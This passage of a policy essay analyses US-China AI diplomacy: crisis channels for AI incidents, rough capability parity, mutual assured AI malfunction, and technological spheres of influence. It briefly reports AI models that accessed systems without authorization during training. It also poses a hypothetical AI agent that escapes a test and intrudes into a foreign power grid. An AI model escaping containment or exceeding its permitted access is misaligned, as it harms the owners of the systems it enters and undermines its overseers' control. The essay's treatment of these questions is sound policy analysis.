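It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Bessent told a New York audience on 10 November that the two countries were still setting up the dialogue, which he said would guard against shared risks and misunderstandings (Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*). A week later the governments had announced no date. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the talks should cover next, still had a caption listing the next round as due that month. By early December neither government appears to have announced that the exchange had happened. Officials may have met quietly or decided that the Shenzhen summit would be enough.

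Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their unfinished business is mainly tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the tariff truce. AI does not seem to be formally on their agenda. Any new guardrail would probably have to come from the two leaders themselves, since Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

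### An AI agent loose in the other country's network

AI systems have already broken into other people's computers by accident. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That summer, OpenAI's models also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download.

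Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and gets into the control network of a Chinese electricity supplier. The supplier's engineers see an intruder working very quickly from American servers. They cannot easily tell it from an attack by the American government.

The warning has to start with the company, which may take days to work out what its agent has done. It then has to reach an official in Washington who is allowed to call Beijing, and nobody has said publicly who that is. Bessent and He Lifeng negotiated the channel, and Fudan University analysts, citing Reuters, said after the May summit that the trade teams were now coordinating AI issues. So the call might go from the Treasury to the vice premier's office. That would connect people who know each other, but neither of them commands the forces that might retaliate. A military line would reach those forces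 faster but might make an accident look like a military matter. The personal envoys that Rudd proposed might be better than either, because each would speak for a president and could bring in the generals and the engineers.

The American official would then have to decide how much to disclose. A useful message would say:

- whose system it is, and that no government agency ordered the intrusion
- when it started, and which Chinese computers it reached
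- what it copied, changed or left behind
- whether it is still running, and how to recognise it
- which flaw in the software let it in.

The last item would help the Chinese engineers most but be the hardest to share. American power companies may use the same software and may not have repaired it yet, and American spies may be using the flaw.

Even a full message might not be believed. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so a bare denial tells Beijing nothing. Let *p* be the probability that Beijing gives to an accident before the call. Let *a* be the chance that Washington would send this particular message if it were innocent, and *g* the chance that it would send it if it were guilty. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an accident after the call is

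*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*g*).

If the message is only a denial, both kinds of sender would send it, so *a* and *g* are both 1 and Beijing's estimate stays at *p*. If the message also includes enough technical detail for Chinese engineers to lock the agent out, an attacker would rarely send it, because it would lose its access. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.9 and *g* is 0.1. If Beijing initially put the chance of an accident at 50 per cent, it should now put it at 90 per cent. If it started at 20 per cent, it should rise to about 69 per cent, which might not be enough for it to call off a retaliation.

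A message is therefore believable if a guilty government would not want to send it. An early warning is believable because an attacker has little reason to report an intruder that the victim hasn't noticed. Switching the agent off while the Chinese engineers watch is less convincing, because it proves only that the Americans can control the agent, and a deliberate attacker could do the same.

If the agent is built on a Chinese model and the victim is American, Beijing might know no more about the attack than Washington does, because most Chinese models are open-weight and the person running the agent could be a criminal in a third country. Bessent has described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. It isn't clear whether that includes a Chinese model that a stranger has downloaded.

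People in both countries recognise these gaps. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argues that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack unless the two share criteria for giving notice and an understanding of how to respond. The Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that negotiators had run short of time in September and meant to take up the specifics in November. The account wanted the two countries to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail, and what should happen to a side that fails to report one. Setting consequences for failing to report goes beyond anything Washington has publicly proposed.

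### Proposals for going further

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to stay modest, with technical experts from both governments meeting regularly to compare how they test models for a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. Each side would adopt whatever safety measures it found useful without bargaining over them, which Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action. The talks would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to abandon open-weight models, which Beijing would see as an attempt to hold it back.

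MacCarthy and Schonander present their proposal as an alternative to two bolder plans. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants a crisis mechanism with red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, the theft of models and their use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines should wait until the two sides trust each other a little more.

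They are probably right that a modest exchange is easier to start and sustain. It would not have helped much with the runaway agent, though. Their plan allows for urgent contact between meetings, but officials would need to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident and what they owe each other, which is much closer to Triolo's plan. Agreeing on when to call requires less trust than agreeing on limits to cyber operations, so the two governments could start with that part of his plan.

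MacCarthy (2026), writing alone in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, makes a more ambitious proposal than the Brookings commentary published the same day. Independent auditors would check models before release for cyber risks, bioweapons risks and loss of human control. A neutral technical body would set the standards. Washington could apply the standards to Chinese open-weight models by requiring the cloud companies and websites that distribute these models to host only certified ones. China might build a similar system or rely on the American one.

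His argument for this is largely commercial. Each country is moving towards banning the other's models as a security threat, and many American companies already use Chinese ones. If both governments could trust the tests, they would have less reason for a ban. But the scheme requires much of what Trump says he will not allow, and Beijing may not want to depend on an American certificate.

The heads of the leading American AI companies have asked for more. Amodei told the UN Security Council in September that governments should start with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and then a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Roytburg points out that large, well-funded companies would find it easiest to comply with such a regime.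 This is a reason to examine the details closely, although a warning system for accidents would not obviously favour anyone.

### Promises that nobody can check

Outsiders cannot see whether a human or a program makes the decisions in a command bunker. A government could endorse the Lima statement, or Bessent's account of what happened in Shenzhen, and then automate any of those decisions. Critics conclude that such declarations are meaningless because governments give up nothing by making them.

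MacCarthy and Schonander's account of Lima suggests that each side already wanted to keep its own nuclear weapons under human control. No president wants to lose that control to a machine, whatever the other president does. If so, neither government has much reason to cheat on the limit, and verification matters less.

This is a good argument about nuclear weapons, but if both countries would have kept humans in charge of them anyway, the declaration is mainly useful for calming fears. A government that believes its rival has automated its nuclear forces may be tempted to automate its own or to act early in a crisis, and a public statement gives it some reason not to.

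The argument is weaker for ordinary warfare, where speed can decide a battle. If commanders would keep a human in charge of their drones and missile defences as long as the enemy did the same, they are in a stag hunt, and a statement that nobody can check gives them only a little of the confidence they need to cooperate. If full automation brings a large enough advantage, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the statement will not restrain them. Bessent said that the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the Shenzhen agreement. His claim is plausible for a nuclear launch but much less so for a fight over the Taiwan Strait, especially when the Pentagon has a strategy for "military AI dominance".

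This objection applies less to the incident channel. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company and Washington stays silent, the Chinese will eventually find the intruder and know that Washington broke its promise to warn them. Each honest warning would also make the next one more believable, so the channel could build trust in a way that a declaration about command bunkers can't.

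### What guardrails ask of Washington and Beijing

To learn about serious AI accidents quickly, Washington would have to require American companies to report them. It would have to tell China about embarrassing failures, including technical details that US intelligence agencies might prefer to keep secret. It would also have to choose one of Bessent's three versions of the military limit and apply it to the Pentagon.

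Beijing would have to state in its own words whether it accepts that limit. Its officials would have to answer the phone during a crisis and help trace attacks that use Chinese open-weight models, even when nobody in China is responsible. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body, might lead the first delegation to the dialogue. Someone of that rank could commit the government, but the delegation would also need engineers who could read an AI agent's logs.

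Both governments would also have to protect the channel from their other disputes. Running it through the trade talks gave it negotiators who meet often and know each other, but the next tariff dispute could close it when it is needed.

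## Accepting rough parity instead of a decisive lead

Accepting rough parity means no longer seeking a decisive lead. It goes further than agreeing to guardrails, because a country can agree to every guardrail and still seek such a lead. Under rough parity, China's AI could be as good as America's or a few months behind, and America could lead in office software while China leads in robots.

Most people who argue for accepting rough parity with China do so because they expect it. Hardly any want it for its own sake, and many would still prefer an American lead. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for parity, yet Chan told Congress that America must keep an edge in the performance of its best models.

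### Why a lead may never become decisive

In *The Myth of the AI Race*, Kahl argues that the contest is splitting into several, over models, computing power, technical standards and the use of AI in machines, and that a lead in one does not automatically carry over to the others. He expects an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American firms sell the most advanced AI services while Chinese firms spread cheaper models around the world and put AI into factories. The factories matter because a country that designs a better missile still has to build it. Kahl notes in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a conversation with Christopher Chivvis, that China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024 and the United States about 35,000.

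The two governments also seem to want different things from AI. Chan says Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. They want useful AI in manufacturing, health care and government. Spending plans fit this account. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But if AGI would let its owner disarm other countries, China would be in danger whether or not it had tried to build AGI.

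A better argument is that methods spread. Chinese companies publish their own innovations, and some have also used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Graylin notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that software is much harder to guard than nuclear material, and America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Claude Mythos Preview looked like a breakthrough in hacking in April 2026, but he says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon proved about as good and was available to the public.

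Some hawks also expect rough parity. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, wants Washington to compete harder with China over values, but thinks the contest is too close for either country to pull far ahead. He adds that diplomacy did more than nuclear superiority to win the Cold War. The nuclear comparison is useful but limited, because it is based on how one government behaved during its four years as the only nuclear power. A different government with a weapon that seemed safer to use might act sooner.

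Graylin's most practical point is that slow military approval can erase a short lead. The American military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for classified work, and he cites reports that planners of the recent operations in Iran used a Claude model that was 20 months old. If China is three months behind, it will have an equivalent model long before the Pentagon approves the American one. A government could still use its lead if it were willing to deploy an untested system in an all-out surprise attack. An intelligence agency might also move faster than the Pentagon, especially in cyber operations.

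The restraint test further strengthens the case for accepting rough parity. If a gap matters only when it threatens the country's survival, the United States can tolerate losing many of these contests.

Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, considers the consequences of being wrong about AI. Sprinters would put everything into reaching AGI first. If they are wrong, the United States will have neglected fighter aircraft and submarines while China consolidated its industrial strength. Skeptics think AGI is decades away and would spend little on it, which could leave the country behind in a decisive technology. Marathoners expect gradual change, sector by sector, and can scale their efforts up or down. Webster recommends the marathon "for now" because AGI seemed unlikely in the near term when he wrote in August 2025, and he advised switching if the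 evidence changed.

### Why a few months could be enough

The evidence has changed since then. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the current speed-up and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it growing over the next year.

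The best argument for a decisive lead is that a company with a better model can use it to build the next one, so a lead of a given number of months need not be worth the same to everyone. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Zvi Mowshowitz draws much the same conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), though he allows that bottlenecks could still appear. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. Drexel had named such a takeoff as the main exception to his argument, but in June he thought researchers were becoming more sceptical of it.

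METR's estimate is very uncertain, though. Its central figure is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

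Unreleased models make the problem worse. A company can use its best model for research before releasing it, and rivals cannot distil a model they can't access. If American companies began keeping their strongest models to themselves, Chinese companies might fall behind without either government knowing by how much.

A model that finds unknown flaws in a rival's software also gives its owner a chance to hack the rival before it can find and fix them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as some of the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute has seen. But this kind of advantage is short-lived, because victims repair flaws once they notice an attack. The leader would therefore have to do enormous damage at once, and be sure of reaching the rival's nuclear forces, many of which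 are off the network.

### How far behind China is

Most public estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the comparison roughly measures the gap between the countries.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the best open-weight model's score and finds when a public closed model first reached it. Barry makes a similar comparison for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. NIST, the American government's standards agency, published its own tests in *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

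| Source and date | Chinese model | Distance behind | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Models that companies have not released |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months in cyber | Every other ability |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short cyber tasks, nearly 7 on long attacks | Networks with active defenders |
| NIST, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber | Chinese models released after June |

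Raschka's figure depends heavily on when models are released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed. His results also show that open-weight status is a poor proxy for nationality. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, even though the United States holds that frontier. The comparison also omits closed Chinese products such as ByteDance's Doubao.

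The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Chris McGuire writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that Moonshot said its earlier Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models. But *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a joint British and American government assessment of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models.

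None of these figures measures how much AI each country can run. In January 2026 Kahl put the American share of the world's AI compute at roughly 70 per cent and the Chinese share at around 10. If the two countries' models were equally good, American companies could run about seven times as many copies as Chinese companies to search for software flaws or test research ideas. How much of this difference comes from chip controls is disputed.

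A country can be well behind in AI and still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 did this despite being six or seven months behind in cyber. If deterrence needs only the ability to do serious harm, rough parity may hold despite a fairly large gap.

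### A steady lag can hide a growing gap

A lag is a length of time, while a capability gap is a difference in what two models can do. Over a short period the two are related by

capability gap = speed of progress × lag.

On 3 December the best closed model in Raschka's comparison scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a gap of 31 points over a 93-day lag, or about 10 points a month. If the American frontier moved at 20 points a month and Chinese companies stayed 93 days behind, the gap would double to about 62 points. Measuring only the lag in days would not show this increase.

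A follower with a constant time lag repeats the leader's path later, so the gap in capability widens when the leader speeds up. If American progress doubles in speed today and China is three months behind, Chinese companies continue at the old speed for three months, until they reach the point where the Americans accelerated. The capability gap doubles during those months. If Chinese companies then speed up as well, the gap stops growing but does not shrink.

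The table below measures the gap in months of progress at the old speed.

| | Lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Americans accelerate | 3 months | 3 |
| A year later, if China accelerates after three months | 3 months | 6 |
| A year later, if China never accelerates | 7.5 months | 15 |

If the speed of progress kept doubling every year, the effect would be much larger. After three years, a steady three-month lag would equal nearly two years of progress at today's pace.

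Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed models, and that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. If the doubling time halved while the lag stayed the same, they could handle tasks about 3 times as long.

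Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, with task length doubling every 3.9 months. At those rates, they would catch up in less than a year. Mozilla advocates for open models, and trends like these rarely hold for long, but the estimate points to a limit of METR's comparison, which measured Anthropic against its own past and not against China.

So far the lag has not grown much. By Raschka's method, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. If American progress doubled in speed during this period, Chinese companies must have accelerated too, at least in the models both sides release. Epoch AI's trend is less favourable to China, with the average lag growing from three months and 7 points in October 2025 to four months and 8 points in the first part of 2026. Neither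 series suggests that the United States is pulling far ahead, although including unreleased models could change that conclusion.

Even doubling the gap in AI capability may not matter if both countries can already do unacceptable damage to each other. It would matter a great deal if the leader's AI could find and repair every flaw that the follower's AI could exploit, because the follower would then lose its means of retaliation. The dispute over parity is about whether AI can ever give one country that kind of protection, which benchmark scores do not measure.

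### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If a lead could become decisive, each country has a motive to stop the other from getting one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, propose to build stability on this motive. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

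Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and go as far as bombing data centres. They would have reason to act even if they expected the state to lose control of its AI, since a runaway system could threaten them too. Knowing this, neither government seeks a decisive lead. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

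In principle this could enforce parity without trust. But MAIM threatens to punish research, which is harder to see than the attacks that nuclear deterrence threatens to punish. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find a rival's progress much harder to observe than the theory assumes. According to Graylin, neither Washington nor Beijing knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved before January 2025.

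Anthropic's case shows how hard it would be to know when a developer has crossed a capability threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had plausibly already passed its early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR could not reach a firmer conclusion even with access to private data, so Chinese intelligence will struggle to reach one.

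Uncertainty of this kind can encourage an early strike. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival is about to gain a decisive lead, which would cost it *D*. Sabotage works with probability *s* and costs *c*, including the likely retaliation. Striking makes sense if

*q* × *s* × *D* > *c*.

If *D* is 100, *s* is one half and *c* is 10, the government should strike once *q* passes 20 per cent, even though there is still an 80 per cent chance that the rival is not about to break away. If the rival is moving its computers into protected sites, so that sabotage will soon work only a quarter of the time, the threshold will rise to 40 per cent. A government that puts *q* at 30 per cent would therefore strike now, because by its own reasoning it would miss its chance by waiting.

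RAND researchers have looked for ways to remove the reason for striking a rival's AI projects. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr assessed MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr has since worked on mutual restraint as an alternative, and Mueller on resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that it is dangerous to believe the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's breakthrough, drawing on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

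The formula shows why resilience could work. If better defences and backup systems cut *D* from 100 to 20, the expected gain from sabotage can never exceed its cost, even when the government is certain that its rival is about to break away. Resilience is also useful if no rival breaks away. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that a country able to absorb AI accidents and misuse will come out ahead in a long competition. But nobody knows how to make a country resilient to a superintelligence, or how a rival could tell that the country had succeeded.

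MAIM probably makes parity less stable overall. The threat of quiet sabotage may discourage a very large and visible project, but it also gives both governments a reason to hide their best work, which makes an early strike tempting. Neither country needs MAIM if Kahl is right that no lead will be decisive. If the sprinters are right that one could be, each side has so much to lose that it might strike on weak evidence, and Webster warns that Beijing could act violently in that scenario.

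### What parity asks of Washington and Beijing

Washington would have to give up both the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants and the lasting settlement that Amodei hopes to win with it. It would have to assume that within months China could do most of what American AI can do today, and therefore spend heavily on repairing software and protecting power grids. American companies could still compete to have the best models. The government would also need a way to reassure Beijing about unreleased models, which may be the hardest requirement because the companies regard the relevant evidence as a trade secret.

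Beijing would have to accept a large American advantage in compute for some years and give up any secret attempt to pull ahead. Webster cites the China specialist Julian Gewirtz's warning that such an attempt is possible. Chinese companies now publish many of their best models, so Washington can test them, as NIST and AISI have done. If the companies stopped publishing them, Beijing would have to offer other evidence of its AI capabilities. Both governments would have to agree not to interfere with each other's data centres.

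Equality would not automatically make these promises easier to keep, since Gan has found that similar rivals are harder to hold to an agreement.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The next year should test the most important claim on each side. If American progress stays at twice its old speed and Chinese companies fail to accelerate, their lag should grow from three months to about seven and a half. That should worry people who expect parity. If the lag stays near three months, methods are still spreading, and people who expect a breakaway should lower their estimates. A fair test would use private benchmarks and include closed Chinese models.

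Repeating METR's study at several companies would help show whether the acceleration compounds. A rise from 1.9 times the old speed to 3 or 4 times would support Cotra's extrapolation, while a figure that stayed near 2 would suggest a bottleneck. If American companies withheld their strongest models for six months and Chinese progress slowed, that would suggest China had relied on copying and that the small lag in public models had overstated its independent ability.

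Cyber exercises could test whether a lead translates into power. One team would use the newest American model to attack a realistic, well-defended network, while the defenders used a model six months older. If the defenders usually held out, a short lead would look much less frightening. AISI's simulated networks do not yet include active defenders, so its present results do not test this.

Neither the United States nor China can conclusively test whether AI can disable a nuclear deterrent without attacking one. Each government can examine its own forces for weaknesses, but it has good reason to keep the results secret. Each may therefore have to decide whether parity is safe while knowing much more about its own vulnerabilities than about the other's.

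## Separate spheres for American and Chinese AI

Even if the United States and China accepted rough parity, they would still compete over whose chips, models and rules the rest of the world uses. Separate spheres would limit that competition by leaving some countries to each side.

### Spheres of influence, from Yalta to Huawei

The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made the best-known recent case for recognising spheres. In *The New Spheres of Influence*, Allison (2020) describes a sphere as a great power's ability to demand deference from other states in its region or to predominantly control it. In *Spheres of Influence*, Etzioni (2015) limits the term to control that falls short of occupation or colonisation. Smaller states in a sphere keep their own governments but lose some of their choices.

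Allison begins with the American diplomat George Kennan, who suggested in February 1945 that Washington and Moscow "divide Europe frankly into spheres of influence". His colleague Charles Bohlen, who was advising Roosevelt at the Yalta conference, replied that no democracy could conduct such a policy. By 1947 Bohlen had concluded that there were "two worlds instead of one". Later presidents condemned Soviet rule in Eastern Europe, but fear of nuclear war kept them from sending troops when Moscow crushed uprisings in Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

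In Allison's account, the whole world became an American sphere of influence after 1991, and American officials mistook this for the end of spheres. China's growth has since ended America's global sphere. Allison wants Washington to accept that other powers have spheres again, though he expects the results to be tragic for many people who relied on American protection. He still wants the United States to use sanctions, support local resisters and assemble a coalition of allies strong enough that China has to adjust to it.

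He also extends the idea beyond geography. America's early lead in building the internet gave its intelligence agencies an unmatched ability to spy on other countries. When Washington later urged governments not to buy 5G equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, one leader complained that his choice was between Chinese hardware that helped China spy and American hardware that helped America spy.

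### A boundary without a treaty

Under a tacit division into technological spheres, the American and Chinese governments would each stop trying to dislodge the other's AI stack from certain markets, without signing a treaty. In countries within China's sphere, Washington would stop threatening penalties for buying Huawei equipment and stop subsidising American bids meant only to displace Chinese ones. American companies could still sell there. Neither government could easily put the arrangement in writing, because a list of countries would insult those on it, and an American president would have to explain conceding some of them to China.

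American neglect has already produced some of this division. Kahl and Mitre say American investment follows the market to wealthy partner countries, leaving much of Africa, Asia and Latin America to China, which offers "good enough" AI and subsidised infrastructure. This pattern would amount to separate spheres only if Washington decided not to reverse it.

An unwritten boundary also has to be easy to see. Soviet tanks marked the one in Europe, but market share would mark one in AI much less clearly. As White House AI czar, David Sacks said that America wins if 80 per cent of the world uses its stack and loses if 80 per cent uses China's. Most plausible outcomes lie in between, and a company that runs a Chinese model on American chips could count for either side.

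### Where the boundary would hold and where it would leak

| Layer | What could hold the boundary | What could cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Few companies can make the best ones, and governments can license exports | Smuggling and resale |
| Data centres | They stay in one place, and inspectors can visit | Foreign tenants working remotely |
| Cloud services and closed models | The provider can cut off a customer | Resellers, and distillation of a model's outputs |
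| Open-weight models | Almost nothing after release | Anyone can copy the files |
| Standards | Governments can write them into law and procurement | Companies can build products that meet both sets |

Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) expects hardware to split while software continues to cross between the two sides. The internet, by contrast, fragmented in its upper layers while its underlying infrastructure stayed unified. The United States starts with most of the world's AI compute, but Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns that a focus on chips, cloud and models misses how China is positioning itself lower down the stack. American hardware needs Chinese gallium and rare earths, so an American hardware sphere would be less separate than it appears.

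Closed models are easy to withhold from foreign users. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to US nationals (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*, 2026). The department later lifted the order, but foreign customers had learned that Washington could cut them off at will.

Open-weight models are the main way Chinese AI gets into the American sphere. Nobody can recall DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi from the computers that already hold them, and enforcing a ban would mean policing every developer. Beijing could stop future models from spreading this way, and it is weighing limits on overseas access to some of China's best models, according to *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, an August 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

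But the leak may matter less than it seems, because China cannot switch off a downloaded model if it falls out with the user's government. The model may still carry censorship or hidden flaws, and users may come to want the next version. By Etzioni's definition, widespread use of Chinese open-weight models doesn't by itself put a country in China's sphere. A country is much closer to being in a foreign power's sphere if its hospitals and ministries run on a foreign company's cloud.

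### How the two stacks are spreading

Washington promotes its AI stack through the American AI Exports Program, which began in 2025 and now has "SI" in its name. The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, which runs the program, says one aim is to reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' AI. Companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

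In November the department chose the first 33 consortia. Each had to offer hardware, data services, models, security and applications together, as Stan (2026) explains in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. American diplomats will show foreign buyers a "menu" of these packages, and the selected packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A second phase lets companies apply for single deals without offering the full stack. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had warned in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could approve deals that industry would have made anyway. The number of packages does not show how many countries will choose American technology because of the programme.

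Washington's chip deal with Qatar looks much like an American sphere, because Qatar would host a large amount of computing power while American companies ran most of it. Washington will allow up to 300,000 advanced chips to go to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 can go to Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The terms cover physical security, remote access and checks on customers.

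Huawei is the obvious hardware supplier for a Chinese sphere, but it also has to serve customers at home. Chan says in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that American controls are slowing Chinese AI labs by limiting their compute. Those labs can't use the chips that Huawei exports, so large exports would probably slow China's own progress until Huawei can make many more.

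Chinese models spread much more easily, though their use is hard to measure. Download counts include people who never run the model and miss copies that pass from one private machine to another. There is better evidence about why companies use them. David Edelman, a former Obama White House official, says in the same Brookings discussion that companies privately admit they use Chinese open models, despite being uncomfortable with them, because the models cost 5 per cent as much as American ones.

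Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on American models, four fifths of it on routine work. Moving the routine work to a Chinese model at 5 per cent of the price would cut the bill to $240,000, with $200,000 for the hard work and $40,000 for the routine work. A sphere that excluded Chinese models would therefore cost the company $760,000 a year, unless the company could find an equally cheap American open-weight model.

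### Malaysia

Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing brought in RM123.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The government describes its policy as neutrality, which a former trade minister said included access to chips from both Nvidia and Huawei.

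A data centre in the southern state of Johor shows how hard it would be to place Malaysia in either the American or the Chinese sphere. The Malaysian company YTL owns the site. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips there for Alibaba. If Alibaba used such chips to train an open-weight model, a company in Texas could download the model on the day of its release.

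Putting Malaysia in an American sphere would mean removing the Chinese tenants. Washington is already pushing in this direction with a November 2026 rule that requires licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia and for chips bound for data centres anywhere that supply Chinese companies with a lot of compute (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)). Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. He also asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify 117 approved projects (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). Days earlier he had said the government was considering a law to monitor how data centres use their chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). Projects that depend on Chinese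 demand have the most to lose (The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026)).

If Washington left Malaysia to China and stopped caring who rented American chips there, Alibaba could rent in Johor the chips it is barred from buying in China, and the export controls would lose much of their force. Washington could concede Malaysia and keep its controls effective only if Malaysia switched to Huawei chips, and Huawei may not have enough to spare.

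The country could instead divide AI by layer, using American chips, hosting few large Chinese tenants and leaving Chinese models free to anyone. Malaysia seems to be heading roughly this way. It has some bargaining power because it does 13 per cent of the world's outsourced chip assembly, testing and packaging. But it needs 50,000 engineers and produces only 5,000 engineering graduates a year, so it can't replace either stack with its own.

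### Advocates, forecasters and Trump

Open advocates of separate AI spheres are hard to find. Allison comes closest, but his essay is about power in general, and he presents spheres as a fact to accept. A strict advocate of foreign policy restraint could go further, since Chinese AI in a distant country's ministries does little to threaten the American homeland.

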